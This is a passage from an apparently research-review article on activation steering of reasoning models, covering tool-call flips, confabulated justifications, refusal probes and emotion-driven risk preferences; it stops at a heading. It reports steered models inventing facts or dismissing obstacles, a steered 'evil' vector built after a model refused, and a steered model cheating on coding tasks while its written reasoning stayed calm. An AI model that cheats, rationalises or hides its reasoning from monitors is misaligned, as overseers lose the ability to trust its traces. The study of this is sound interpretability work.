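Esakkiraja and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, which can run with or without a reasoning trace, and GLM-Z1-9B, which they ran only with one. They tested the models on two benchmarks. In NVIDIA's When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that no available tool can help. The other combined two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one with simple requests that a tool can handle and one with requests that none of the tools fits.

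The probes could usually predict the action before the trace began. This early prediction agreed with the one at the end of the trace in more than 80% of cases, and the later prediction matched the action almost perfectly. Where the two predictions differed, the trace may have changed the decision, or the early probe may have misclassified it.

Models also seem to decide early whether to refuse a request. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on the activations at the first token of the trace in four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B. The probes predicted refusal with scores of 0.84 to 0.95, while a control that used only that token's identity stayed close to chance.

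Thinking usually didn't change whether a model refused or complied. When Ri and colleagues compared each model with and without thinking, the majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Some traces swung between arguments for refusing and for complying, but in about 74% of these swings, the response was already almost certain, much like the decorative self-checks in mathematics traces.

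Early decisions are less common when a question requires more reasoning. On general-knowledge questions, Boppana and colleagues could read the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B near the start of the trace, but on graduate-level science their early readings were close to chance. Cox and colleagues' probes scored at least 0.988 on questions about anachronisms but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where written reasoning improved the models' accuracy most.

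A direction that predicts a tool call may not represent a judgement that the tool is needed. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) counted a tool as necessary if the model, without it, got the question wrong in at least one of ten attempts. Probes could often detect both this need and whether the model would call the tool. In the later layers, just before the model started writing, the directions for need and action were nearly perpendicular. Qwen3-4B's decisions about calling a tool conflicted with its need on 26.5% of arithmetic questions and 41.8% of factual ones. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also found that probes could detect need before generation, with scores of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models, even where a model failed to act on it.

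Esakkiraja and colleagues built their vector from the models' behavior, so it may mostly push the model toward calling a tool without changing its assessment of the tools. That would produce traces in which the model correctly notes that no tool fits and then calls one anyway. Comparing the steering vector with the directions for need and action in the same model would test this.

Steering might also work more crudely, by raising the probability of the words in a tool call. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested this for tool choice. At the last layer, steering may simply have raised the score of the new tool's name. At middle layers, steering still worked after the researchers removed the part of the steering vector that directly favours that name, so it was also affecting the choice itself.

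### Flip rates with and without thinking

Esakkiraja and colleagues used 100 requests for each test. In some tests, the unsteered model had called a tool on every request, and they steered it against calling. In the others, it had not called a tool on any request, and they steered it toward calling. The flip rates below are for the highest steering strength.

| Model and benchmark | Call suppressed, thinking | Call suppressed, no thinking | Call induced, thinking | Call induced, no thinking |
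|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | – | 21% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | – | 79% | – |

Flip rates in Qwen3-4B were higher with thinking than without, but they should be lower if reasoning protected the original decision. The gap was 33 percentage points for induced calls on When2Call (95% interval roughly 20 to 46). The 6-point gap for suppressed calls on BFCL could easily be chance, and at a lower strength the two modes tied at 12%.

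This doesn't show that reasoning itself makes a model easier to steer. The edit applied to every token, so a model that wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning was steered several hundred more times before it acted. Esakkiraja and colleagues also seem to have built the vector from runs with thinking on, so it may fit runs with thinking off less well. Steering only the prompt in both modes would remove the difference in the number of steered tokens.

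*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) found a similar pattern by prompting Qwen3-32B rather than changing its activations. The experiment placed positive or negative accounts in the context before the model made a choice. Positive accounts raised the rate of less cautious choices by 31 points without thinking and by 55 with it. Negative accounts lowered the rate by 24 points without thinking and by 30 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the rate with thinking fell from 33% to 3%, so it had little room to fall further. In this experiment, thinking amplified the effect of positive accounts and showed no sign of countering the effect of negative ones.

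GLM-Z1-9B's results on When2Call are harder to explain. Its flip rate for suppressed calls was 10%, 9% and 11% at the three steering strengths, so tripling the strength made no visible difference. A vector for an unrelated true-or-false decision flipped none, which suggests that the flips weren't just nearly tied decisions that any disturbance would change. The same model was very easy to steer on BFCL, where Esakkiraja and colleagues used larger values of α because its activation vectors were longer.

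The paper's counts also differ slightly for suppressed calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. The paper reports a flip rate of 49%, but its breakdown of trace lengths lists 45 flipped and 55 resisted runs. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion here.

### What the models wrote when they changed course

To see how the reasoning changed, Esakkiraja and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. Each judge read a request with its unsteered and steered responses, then put the steered response into one of six classes. The table combines the results for both steered models and both benchmarks, counting only the 602 of about 800 pairs on which the judges agreed.

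| Class | What the steered response does | Call induced, flipped | Call induced, resisted | Call suppressed, flipped | Call suppressed, resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated support | Invents facts, default values or user wishes | 108 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Constraint override | Notes an obstacle, then dismisses it on weak grounds | 48 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Seamless divergence | Argues fluently for a different action | 1 | 2 | 23 | 1 |
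| Inflated deliberation | Hedges and re-evaluates much more | 0 | 28 | 29 | 76 |
| Decision instability | Argues toward one action, then shifts | 4 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
| No meaningful difference | Differs only on the surface | 0 | 120 | 0 | 119 |
| Total | | 161 | 154 | 88 | 199 |

The judges' agreement is reasonable evidence that the classes are recognisable, but the paper overstates how unlikely they were to agree by chance. It puts that probability at 1 in 36, which is the chance that both judges pick one particular class. They could match on any of the six classes, so two judges guessing uniformly would agree 1 time in 6 (6 × 1/36).

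Even that baseline is too low, because some classes were much more common than others. If both judges had assigned classes at random, with the frequencies found among the agreed cases, they would have matched on about 45% of Qwen3-4B's induced calls in When2Call, but they matched on 93%. Agreement was lowest, at 62%, for GLM-Z1-9B's induced calls on BFCL. The most common disagreement there, in 16 of 38 cases, was between confabulated support and constraint override, both of which involve weak reasons for the imposed call.

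When steering induced a tool call, the models usually rationalised it, inventing support or overriding a constraint in 156 of the 161 flipped runs. In the "baby Shark" trace, for example, Qwen3-4B wrote that its only tool didn't fit the request and then used it anyway.

Part of this result follows from the task. A tool call needs arguments, such as a city or a date, and When2Call includes some requests because the user left one out. A model steered into calling the tool must supply the missing argument, and the judges would count an invented value as confabulated support. Declining a call requires no invented value, which probably explains some of the contrast with suppressed calls, where only 4 of 88 flipped runs contained invented support.

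When steering suppressed a call, the models' reasoning more often justified not making it. In one example, a user asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The probe gave a probability of 0.9992 that Qwen3-4B would call the search tool, and without steering the model called it after a few sentences. With steering, the model wrote that the tool's description used "New York, NY" as its example and that it might need a state as well as a city. It then wrote "wait" and went over the point again. The trace grew to 2.87 times its original length and ended with a request for more information.

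A reader who saw only the steered trace might think the model was being careful. Each doubt is at least arguable, and nothing in the text is plainly false. This kind of rationalisation may be harder to catch than an invented fact because the model applies an unusually strict standard to an ordinary request.

The judges could see which response was steered and what each model finally did, which may have encouraged them to read a changed decision as badly supported. Hiding this information and having them judge the steered trace alongside unsteered traces that reached the same action would show how much of the weak reasoning comes from steering.

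### Did the resisted runs go back, or did they never move?

In 353 of the agreed pairs, the steered model kept its original decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues call these runs "resisted", but a run counts as a reversion only if the model first leaned toward the steered option. They didn't force early answers during the steered traces, so the judges' classes are the best available guide to whether that happened.

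In 239 of the 353 runs, the judges saw no meaningful difference from the unsteered response. In most of these runs, steering probably never shifted the model's leaning. In some, the model may have leaned toward the steered choice early and then reverted without leaving a trace in the text, which would look the same to the judges.

Another 104 runs showed inflated deliberation. In some of these, the model may have leaned toward the steered option and then turned back, while in others it may have written more without changing its leaning. Only two runs showed decision instability, the class that most resembles a visible reversion. Visible reversions therefore made up between 1% and 30% of the resisted runs, depending on how many of the inflated deliberation runs count. The true figure could fall outside this range because the sample leaves out pairs on which the judges disagreed. For suppressed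 calls on BFCL, the judges most often disagreed about whether a run showed inflated deliberation or decision instability.

Visible wavering was a poor sign of resistance in these traces, as it was much more common when the model gave in. Of the 38 runs that the judges classed as unstable, 36 ended at the steered choice. Most of them came from one setting, GLM-Z1-9B with suppressed calls on BFCL, and judges may be quicker to see a shift when the final action has changed.

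The Quintana Roo trace, with its long doubt about states and cities, is the best published candidate for a reversion. After the "but wait", Qwen3-4B wrote that it should inform the user, which would have meant not calling the weather tool. It then wrote "however", reasoned that the tool could perhaps handle regions, and made the original call after 3.57 times as much text.

As in the "baby Shark" trace, the "wait" introduced reasoning that favoured the steered option, and the model later turned back from that option without a "wait". Forcing an answer before the "but wait", after the doubt about cities, and near the end would show whether the model's leaning actually changed during the Quintana Roo run.

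Another resisted run shows a smaller slip. A user asked for an application's name and version, and steering pushed Qwen3-4B toward a tool call. The model wrote that it needed a weather function, which it did not have. It then went through its four actual tools, found that none fitted, and declined to make a call. The model may have briefly leaned toward a call and then reverted, or steering may have introduced a stray phrase without changing the decision. The first explanation seems unlikely, because the probe's estimate of the probability of a call without steering was less than one in a hundred million.

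The length of the traces gives a mixed picture.

| Resisted runs | Mean trace without steering (tokens) | Mean trace with steering (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, call suppressed | 208 | 477 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, call induced | 158 | 156 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, call suppressed | 266 | 474 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, call induced | 307 | 305 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call, call suppressed | 678 | 645 |
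| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call, call induced | 261 | 365 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL, call suppressed | 259 | 565 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL, call induced | 709 | 819 |

Qwen3-4B resisted induced calls with no extra text on either benchmark, so keeping a decision under steering doesn't in general take longer reasoning. The growth from 208 to 477 tokens may depend more on whether the tool vector is added or subtracted. If the vector partly overlaps with the confidence direction described earlier, subtracting it would make the model backtrack more, and the long passages of doubt would be a direct effect of the steering.

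The unsteered lengths are a better indicator of which decisions survive. In Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the resisted runs had averaged 208 and 158 tokens without steering, while the flipped runs had averaged 537 and 420. Resisted runs also tended to be shorter without steering in nearly every other setting. Models usually write less when a decision is clear-cut, so the strength of the original leaning seems to matter a great deal. A clear-cut decision may survive without any correction because the steering is too weak to change it.

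Unsteered models sometimes overturn an early leaning too. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is the right answer, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in only 10, nine of them with thinking on. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in five of the six driving runs he could test.

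Those runs look like late corrections of a wrong default, though there were only six and the oracle was unreliable. When Jo asked the oracle an open question about the model's answer, it succeeded in 2 of 16 cases, even with the answer already in the text. It succeeded in 11 of 16 when the question named both options.

Jo also found an error that could easily affect steering experiments. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking seemed to reduce the rate of wrong recommendations to between 45% and 95%, depending on the prompt, but many of the traces had hit the limit before reaching an answer. With 4,096 tokens, the rate was 85% to 100%. Steering often lengthens traces, so a tight limit could cut off more steered runs than unsteered ones and make the model look more resistant than it is.

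### False premises and conclusions that don't follow

Cox and colleagues studied the same question in five instruction-tuned chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logic, sports and whether an action is socially acceptable. Four worked examples in the prompt showed them how to reason briefly before answering.

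The researchers first checked how much the answer depended on this reasoning. When they replaced it with an ellipsis, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 model-task combinations. When they replaced it with similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer, the answer changed much more often, with rates reaching 52% to 78% on anachronisms. The models often started with a default answer but changed it when the reasoning implied a different one.

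They then took questions each model had answered correctly and steered the model along the direction that predicted the answer. Steering flipped answers in all five models, and did so more often than random vectors of equal length did. GPT-5-mini judged whether each flipped trace contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from the reasoning before it.

Confabulation means the model states something false and then reasons correctly from it. In one run, steering led a model to write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the steered answer that a sentence about him was plausible. Non-entailment means the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

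These failures suggest two ways the vector can change the answer. In confabulation, steering changes the text, and the answer follows from the changed text. In non-entailment, the text still supports the original answer, and only the final choice changes. Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its answer, so the vector may have changed the answer tokens directly in the non-entailment runs.

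Many traces had both faults, a combination Cox and colleagues label hallucination. To check the judge's consistency, they randomly sampled 200 of the classified traces. The judge had labelled 108 of these as hallucination, 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 5 as sound. A second pass gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation is evidence against a general collapse of reasoning, because the model has to choose a false premise that supports its answer. That is a good argument for the 47 confabulated traces, but in more than half of the sample the reasoning was wrong and also failed to support the answer, which is what damaged reasoning would look like. Hallucination became more common as the steering strength rose, so these figures mix runs at moderate strengths with runs close to breakdown. The comparison with random vectors is stronger evidence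 that the direction itself matters.

The chat models had little chance to correct themselves, since they copied a short reasoning pattern from the prompt. Their results show that steering can make a model justify an answer, but not what the same model would do if it reasoned at length and routinely checked its work.

### Why did GPT-OSS-20B barely move?

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The vectors flipped few answers on all four tasks, hardly more than random vectors did. The early probes were also weaker than in the chat models on most tasks. The exception was anachronisms, where the probe scored above 0.9 but steering still didn't work, so steering can't always change an answer that a probe can read early.

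Their explanation is that training in reasoning makes the final answer depend more on the trace and less on the early leaning. Some evidence fits this. Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict GPT-OSS-20B's tool decisions before the trace, but these early predictions agreed less with predictions made at the end of the trace than they did for Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, found that when Qwen3 models think, the best place to detect a coming tool-use mistake moves from the end of the prompt to the end of the trace. Thinking also reduced needless tool calls and increased missed ones, so the trace changes some decisions.

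Reliance on the trace can't be the whole explanation, though, because it protects a model only if steering doesn't change the trace. When steering does change it, a model that follows its trace closely should be easier to steer, and Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with thinking on.

Not all reasoning models rely heavily on their traces. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan et al., 2025) compared models' answers before and after their reasoning, mostly on commonsense and analytical questions. Distills of R1 changed their answer in 65% of cases. Two reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, changed theirs in only 24%, about the same as instruction-tuned models at 25%. The comparison didn't include GPT-OSS-20B. A low rate of change doesn't prove that the trace has no influence, because a model can also use its trace to confirm an answer.

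The type of question might matter instead. Most of Cox and colleagues' questions have a correct answer that the model can work out again during its trace, while a slightly vague request leaves room to argue for or against a tool call. They also steered the model only on questions it had answered correctly, whereas Esakkiraja and colleagues selected requests by what the model did, whether or not it was right.

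But the division between factual and discretionary questions doesn't fit all the results. GPT-OSS-20B also resisted steering on social acceptability, the most discretionary of the four tasks. And steering changed the decision on "baby Shark", which has a fairly clear right answer because a volume control can't play a song. A fair comparison would test the same model on both kinds of question, matched for how strongly it favours its original choice.

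A technical explanation is that the steering method doesn't suit the model. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because, they say, this architecture needs a different technique.

In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) give good reason to doubt this. They added an ordinary difference-in-means vector to five models, including GPT-OSS-20B and a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3. Negative steering reduced the rate of tool calls to zero in all five, and positive steering raised it to 100% in four, including both mixture-of-experts models. Some of GPT-OSS-20B's extra calls named tools that don't exist, so the steering also caused damage. Goodfire's experiments on DeepSeek R1 show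 that steering can affect a mixture-of-experts model while it reasons.

Chen and colleagues had to bypass the reasoning in models that reason first, because they couldn't otherwise read the decision. Their success with GPT-OSS-20B therefore shows that the method doesn't fail in general, but reasoning could still undo its effect. Their task also differed from Cox and colleagues', so the difference between the two results could come from the reasoning trace, the question, or both.

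Cox and colleagues' method could also have contributed. They began steering only after the prompt, which left the activations at the end of the prompt unchanged. Those activations encode the model's early leaning, and the model can draw on them when it generates each later token. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the prompt as well, so their models had no unedited record of the original decision at the steered layer. The chat models flipped even with an unedited prompt, but a long trace gives a model many more chances to draw on the prompt's activations.

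The steering may also have been too weak relative to GPT-OSS-20B's activations. Random vectors had little effect on this model either, although they flipped up to about half of the answers in the chat models. Weak steering is unlikely to explain the results across the whole range of strengths, because Cox and colleagues excluded random-vector results wherever they could read fewer than half of the answers.

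The most direct test would apply Chen and colleagues' tool vector to GPT-OSS-20B on the same requests, once with the reasoning bypassed and once with a full trace. If the tool-call rate changed only without the trace, the reasoning would probably be what blocks the steering, and forcing the model to answer at points along the trace would show whether it first leaned toward the steered action. If the rate changed in both cases, the explanation would more likely lie in Cox and colleagues' questions or in how they applied the vector.

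## What happens when the steered inclination is a preference or an emotion?

If steering makes a model choose a volume control to play a song, the model can tell from the prompt that it made a mistake, because a volume control can't play songs. A steered preference usually can't be checked this way. For example, if a model normally chooses a holiday now over a longer one next year, and steering makes it choose to wait, nothing in the question shows that waiting is wrong.

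No published experiment reports how often a DeepSeek-R1 model steered toward a preference, risk attitude or moral position writes "wait" and returns to its unsteered choice. The closest evidence is an observation about GPT-OSS-20B, reported without a count, and a few transcripts from Qwen3. Researchers have better measurements of how far steering shifts a model's choices, but these don't show what happened to those choices within each trace.

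### What a model could go back to

*When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) gives an example in which a model chooses between a holiday now and a longer, better one in a year. The unsteered model chooses to go now and explains the trade-off. The steered model writes only that it prefers to wait. Since it gives no reason, there is no false premise for the model to correct later.

In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) studied whether an assistant relies on a user's claim that it can't verify, such as a professional credential. They wrote 2,000 conversations, each with two helpful replies, only one of which relies on the claim. Steering could raise or lower trust in six instruction-tuned models, even when the vector was applied only to the user's last message. In that case, the models kept the imposed attitude while writing unsteered replies, although they still had access to the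 steered activations from the message.

A model steered away from a preference has no factual error to correct, so if it returns to that preference, one possible reason is how strong the preference was. Cox and colleagues argue that a model with limited computation may do better to revert to a confident initial belief than to follow reasoning that contradicts it. That makes sense for factual questions, where the initial belief is often right. Returning to a preference saves computation but doesn't make the answer more accurate.

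Instructions, including rules learned in training, could also lead a steered model to correct itself. So could a default rule, such as choosing the option with the highest expected value (the average payoff, weighted by probability). Such a rule helps only when it favours one option. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) offers the chat model Gemma 2 9B a choice between a 5% chance of $100 and a certain $5. Both have an expected value of $5, so the rule can't correct steering towards either one.

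### The closest direct reports

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered GPT-OSS-20B toward a trait they call "evil". The model refused to write the examples they needed to build a vector, so they took one from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous. They then added this vector to the original model at one layer on every pass.

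The steered model's answers averaged 62 out of 100 for evil at the best setting (layer 14, strength 2.5), with a standard deviation of 44. If every answer had scored either 0 or 100, the standard deviation would have been about 49, so most answers were probably either clearly evil or clearly not.

Some of the steered runs still ended in refusals. When Zeng and colleagues read the traces, they found that the model detected that its reasoning was heading toward harmful content and turned back to text that followed its safety policy. This is the closest reported case to a reversion under trait steering. However, they don't say how many runs did this or whether the model wrote "wait" when it turned back, and they ran no random-vector control.

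The model's training is a likely explanation. OpenAI trained it to consult safety policies in its reasoning before it answers, so it has a learned rule to return to. Harmful text in a trace is also easy to recognise, like the off-topic passages that made Llama-3.3-70B start over. A mild preference for money today over money tomorrow breaks no policy and doesn't produce text that is so easy to recognise.

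The model's architecture can't fully explain why Cox and colleagues could barely steer GPT-OSS-20B, because here a simple difference-in-means vector had a large effect on the same model while it was reasoning.

There is less evidence for R1 models. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) steered the 14B Qwen distill toward roles in problem solving, such as a planner or an "arbiter" who commits to an answer. Steering toward different roles in different paragraphs raised multiple-choice accuracy from 62.3% to 64.5%. They didn't steer preferences or count reversions.

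One of their traces suggests a problem with using reversion to test a steered preference. When they added the arbiter vector in the fourth paragraph of the trace, the model committed to a solution and stopped reasoning. A vector for a decisive or confident personality could likewise end a trace before the model can reconsider. The lack of a reversion would then be weak evidence that the preference stands up to further thought.

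An exploratory project on two R1 distills used steering to undo a trained behaviour. A researcher fine-tuned the 8B Llama distill to write irrelevant traces followed by correct answers, then built steering vectors from the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. Subtracting the vector from the start of the trace restored coherent reasoning, and at a strength of about 1 it removed the trained behaviour entirely. Adding such vectors to the original distill had little or no effect.

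The fine-tuned model also returned to its ordinary reasoning on its own, and more often the less a question resembled its training examples. But there is no sign that it reversed an initial inclination within a trace.

In the project's other experiment, the 1.5B Qwen distill answered questions that included a biasing hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion. Steering against admitting the hint's influence didn't stop the model from mentioning it, but the mentions usually came much later in the trace. The researcher spent a couple of days on the project, used about 50 examples of each type in the hint experiment, and doesn't report a reversion rate.

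### Preferences without a trace

The clearest evidence that emotion vectors change preferences comes from an experiment that gave the model no chance to revise its answer. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data into tables or being trusted with something important. They started the answer with an opening bracket and compared the model's scores for "A" and "B" as the next token.

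Researchers used a model's choices between every pair of 64 activities to give each activity an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players from their results against one another. They then added an emotion vector to the tokens describing half of the activities. A "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and a "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had liked two activities equally before one was steered, it would then choose the steered one about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" vector.

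Repeating the experiment with a full reasoning trace before each choice would show how much of the shift remains after reasoning. The wording of the trace might not help much in judging this, because the vector may still be influencing a model whose trace sounds neutral again. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that steering Claude toward "desperate" made it cheat more on programming tasks, yet in some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

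### A sure sum or a gamble

The most detailed study of steered preferences in reasoning models is by Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*. Most of their analysis concerns Qwen3-4B with thinking on. In one task, the model chooses between a certain sum S and a gamble that pays G with probability p and otherwise nothing. The difference in expected value is

ΔEV = pG − S

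The certain sums ranged from $10 to $100 and the probabilities from 30% to 70%. The researchers set each prize so that the gamble was worth between 15% less and 15% more than the certain sum. They then fitted a curve to the share of gambles that the model accepted:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τΔEV + b))

Here τ sets how sharply the model responds to expected value, and b shifts the point at which it switches to gambling. If b is zero, the model switches where the two options have the same expected value. If b is negative, the gamble must be worth more than the certain sum before the model switches. With invented values of τ = 1 and b = −2, it would accept half of the gambles worth $2 more than the certain sum and 95% of those worth $5 more.

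Without steering, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the certain amount to the gamble at about ΔEV = 0, although nobody had told it to maximise its winnings. For example, one choice in the experiment's grid is between $20 for certain and a 40% chance of $55. The gamble is worth 0.4 × $55 = $22, so ΔEV is $2 and the unsteered model would be expected to gamble. If the prize were $45, the gamble would be worth $18 and the model would be expected to take the $20.

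### Fear from a vector and fear from a prompt

Tak and colleagues made the model fearful in two ways. One was a prompt to pretend to be a human who feels fear. The other was a steering vector built from texts labelled as fearful or neutral, which they added at layers 25 and 26 throughout the trace and the answer. They rescaled the vector to a length of one, so the steering strength (35 in the main experiments) is also the length of the added vector.

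With the fear prompt, the model almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Milder wording didn't reliably prevent this, and even "mild" fear could bring gambling close to zero. With the steering vector, the model became more cautious but still accepted more gambles as their expected value rose.

A second fitted curve shows how this works for the $55 gamble. It assumes that the model values an amount x as x^ρ. If ρ is 1, each extra dollar counts the same, and if ρ is lower, large prizes count for less than their dollar value. The fear vector lowered ρ from about 0.95 toward 0.8 as the steering strength increased. The comparison below uses those values of ρ and the stated probability without adjustment.

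| Exponent ρ | Value of a 40% chance of $55 | Value of a certain $20 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no risk aversion) | 22.0 | 20.0 | Gamble |
| 0.95 (weaker fear vector) | 18.0 | 17.2 | Gamble |
| 0.8 (stronger fear vector) | 9.9 | 11.0 | Certain $20 |

With ρ at 0.8, the gamble would become the better option again only if the prize rose to about $63. The fearful model therefore still weighs payoffs against risk, but it requires a higher payoff to accept the same risk.

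The same contrast appeared when the model could lose money on a coin flip. Without steering, it weighed gains and losses about equally. As the fear vector grew stronger, it came to weigh losses about 1.5 times as heavily as gains, so it would need a possible win of $12 to accept a possible loss of $8. With the fear prompt, the model rejected every coin flip.

The prompt's effect may be less absolute than it looks, because no gamble in the first task had an expected value more than about 15% above the certain sum. A model that accepted only gambles worth at least twice the certain sum would produce the same flat line. At high vector strengths, choices became less responsive to expected value, and the smooth pattern didn't appear in every model or task.

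The traces suggest why the two methods differ. With the prompt, the model reasons calmly about what a frightened person would choose, and the instruction remains in context to support that choice. With the vector, the trace itself becomes emotional, but the prompt contains no instruction to be afraid, so if the model works out the expected values, it has no reason in the prompt to set them aside.

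Expected value is therefore a plausible reference point for gambles with stated odds, but it is less useful elsewhere, even for the same model. Tak and colleagues offered the model a prize for drawing a red ball from one of two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and the other with an unknown mix. The researchers treated the urns as equal in expected value, yet the model strongly preferred the known one. When it chose between money now and more money later, its choices implied that longer waits needed less compensation. No calculation settles such questions, so steering would have to contend with the model's existing habits.

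### Does thinking steady a choice or amplify an emotion?

Tak and colleagues tested models' consistency using four conditions from the theory of rational choice. One is transitivity, which means that a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Models with thinking on met the conditions more often than models without it, and emotional steering reduced their scores only modestly.

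Tak and colleagues also found that thinking can make models more susceptible to induced emotion, and they suggest this is because reasoning lets a model rationalise the emotion. In some models, steering toward anger made them recommend more blame and punishment when thinking was on. With thinking off, the shift was weaker, absent or reversed.

These findings are compatible, because consistency doesn't depend on which preference a model has. If a model always takes the certain sum over a gamble, its choices are perfectly transitive. Two of the four tests also included an instruction to maximise money, so the higher scores may partly reflect better arithmetic and closer attention to instructions.

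Part of the amplification may come from models performing poorly without thinking. Their choices often barely responded to expected value, and one chat model mostly picked an urn based on the order of the options. An emotion can't do much to a preference that the model isn't expressing. Thinking also exposes many more tokens to a steering vector, as in the tool-call experiments, where Esakkiraja and colleagues saw higher flip rates with thinking on. This added exposure can't explain the effects of emotional prompts, which don't involve a vector.

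Thinking didn't amplify every emotional effect. When models judged whether a student or employee had broken a rule, neither anger nor sadness reliably made them rely more on stereotypes. The effect of reasoning on a steered preference seems to depend on the model and the decision, so a single reversion rate for all preferences would probably mean little.

### Second thoughts in the published traces

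Tak and colleagues publish a few complete traces. In one question, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $105 tomorrow, $100 today and "Indifferent". Without steering, it went back and forth over interest rates and answered "Indifferent". With the fear vector at strength 100, it wrote "I'm shaking. Wait, no, that's not right" and then that it should think about the money.

The model alternated several times between denying fear and expressing it, and finally chose $100 today. The "waits" corrected the emotional wording, but the model didn't return to its unsteered choice, and the trace is closer to a breakdown than to a considered change of mind. The model had also misread the question as asking which option was worse, so its final answer is hard to interpret.

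Another question shows why researchers can't infer a choice from the trace alone. Qwen3-8B was offered a choice between $20 and $30. Without steering, the model concluded in its trace that it should respond "Indifferent" because an AI can't receive money, but its final answer was the $30. With an anger vector, it argued for the $30 and also chose it. A researcher who compared only the traces might wrongly think that steering had changed the choice.

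The clearest rationalisation came when Qwen3-4B answered a moral question under a fear prompt. It could save one life for certain, or choose a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. The second option is better in every case because it saves at least three people. The model calculated that this option would save 3.5 lives on average and wrote several times that it was the right answer. The model then wrote "wait", added that it was supposed to be afraid, and chose to save one.

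Here, the instruction in the prompt led the model away from the better option. A steering vector gives the model no such instruction to recall, so this trace doesn't show what steering alone would do. The researchers also selected these single examples to illustrate differences in tone, so the examples can't show how often either kind of turn happens.

### A weaker effect or a change of mind?

The choice curves record only final answers, so they can't show whether the fear vector's moderate effect is a partial reversion, in which the model starts out afraid, works out the expected value and decides to gamble after all. Tak and colleagues also used greedy decoding, so a gradual rise in a curve reflects different answers to different gambles rather than varying answers to the same one.

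Suppose a model without steering accepts 98 out of 100 favourable gambles, both when forced to answer early and at the end. With a fear vector, it accepts 70 at the end. If it also accepted 70 in the early answer, the vector had an effect of 28 points from the start, and all of that effect lasted. If it accepted only 10 early on, the effect fell from 88 points to 28, so retention is 28/88, or about 32%. The final result is the same in both cases, but only the second involves reversions.

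The way the effect of steering depends on expected value also doesn't show whether the model overcame fear by calculating. If it did, steering should matter least when one option is clearly better. But the fitted curve predicts the same pattern without any change of mind, because a fixed push toward safety changes few decisions when the alternative is much more valuable.

Steering may also have a small effect because the vector represents the preference poorly. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* built two vectors for risk attitude in Gemma 2 9B from two ways of measuring how the model judges gambles. The correlation between them was −0.63 at the first layer, 0.04 at layer 10 and 0.64 at layer 41. At many layers, at least one of the vectors must be a poor match for whatever the model uses to choose, and a small effect from such a vector isn't evidence of resistance to steering.

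Similar caution applies to traits that don't respond to steering. Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of 19 general personality and style traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B, but only 7 were in GPT-OSS-20B. Another 7 barely moved in GPT-OSS-20B because the model already showed them too strongly for them to increase much. Only forced answers or other measurements taken during the trace could show whether steering had an early effect on the remaining traits that the reasoning then undid.

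## Does steering the reasoning last better than steering the answer?

Most experiments on tool calls, preferences and emotions apply the steering vector from the first token of the trace to the last token of the answer. If the model's choice changes, the steering may have changed the reasoning that led to the answer, or it may have changed the answer directly as the model wrote it. The model can still correct a change to its reasoning before it answers, but it usually does no further reasoning once it starts writing the answer.

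### Four versions of one experiment

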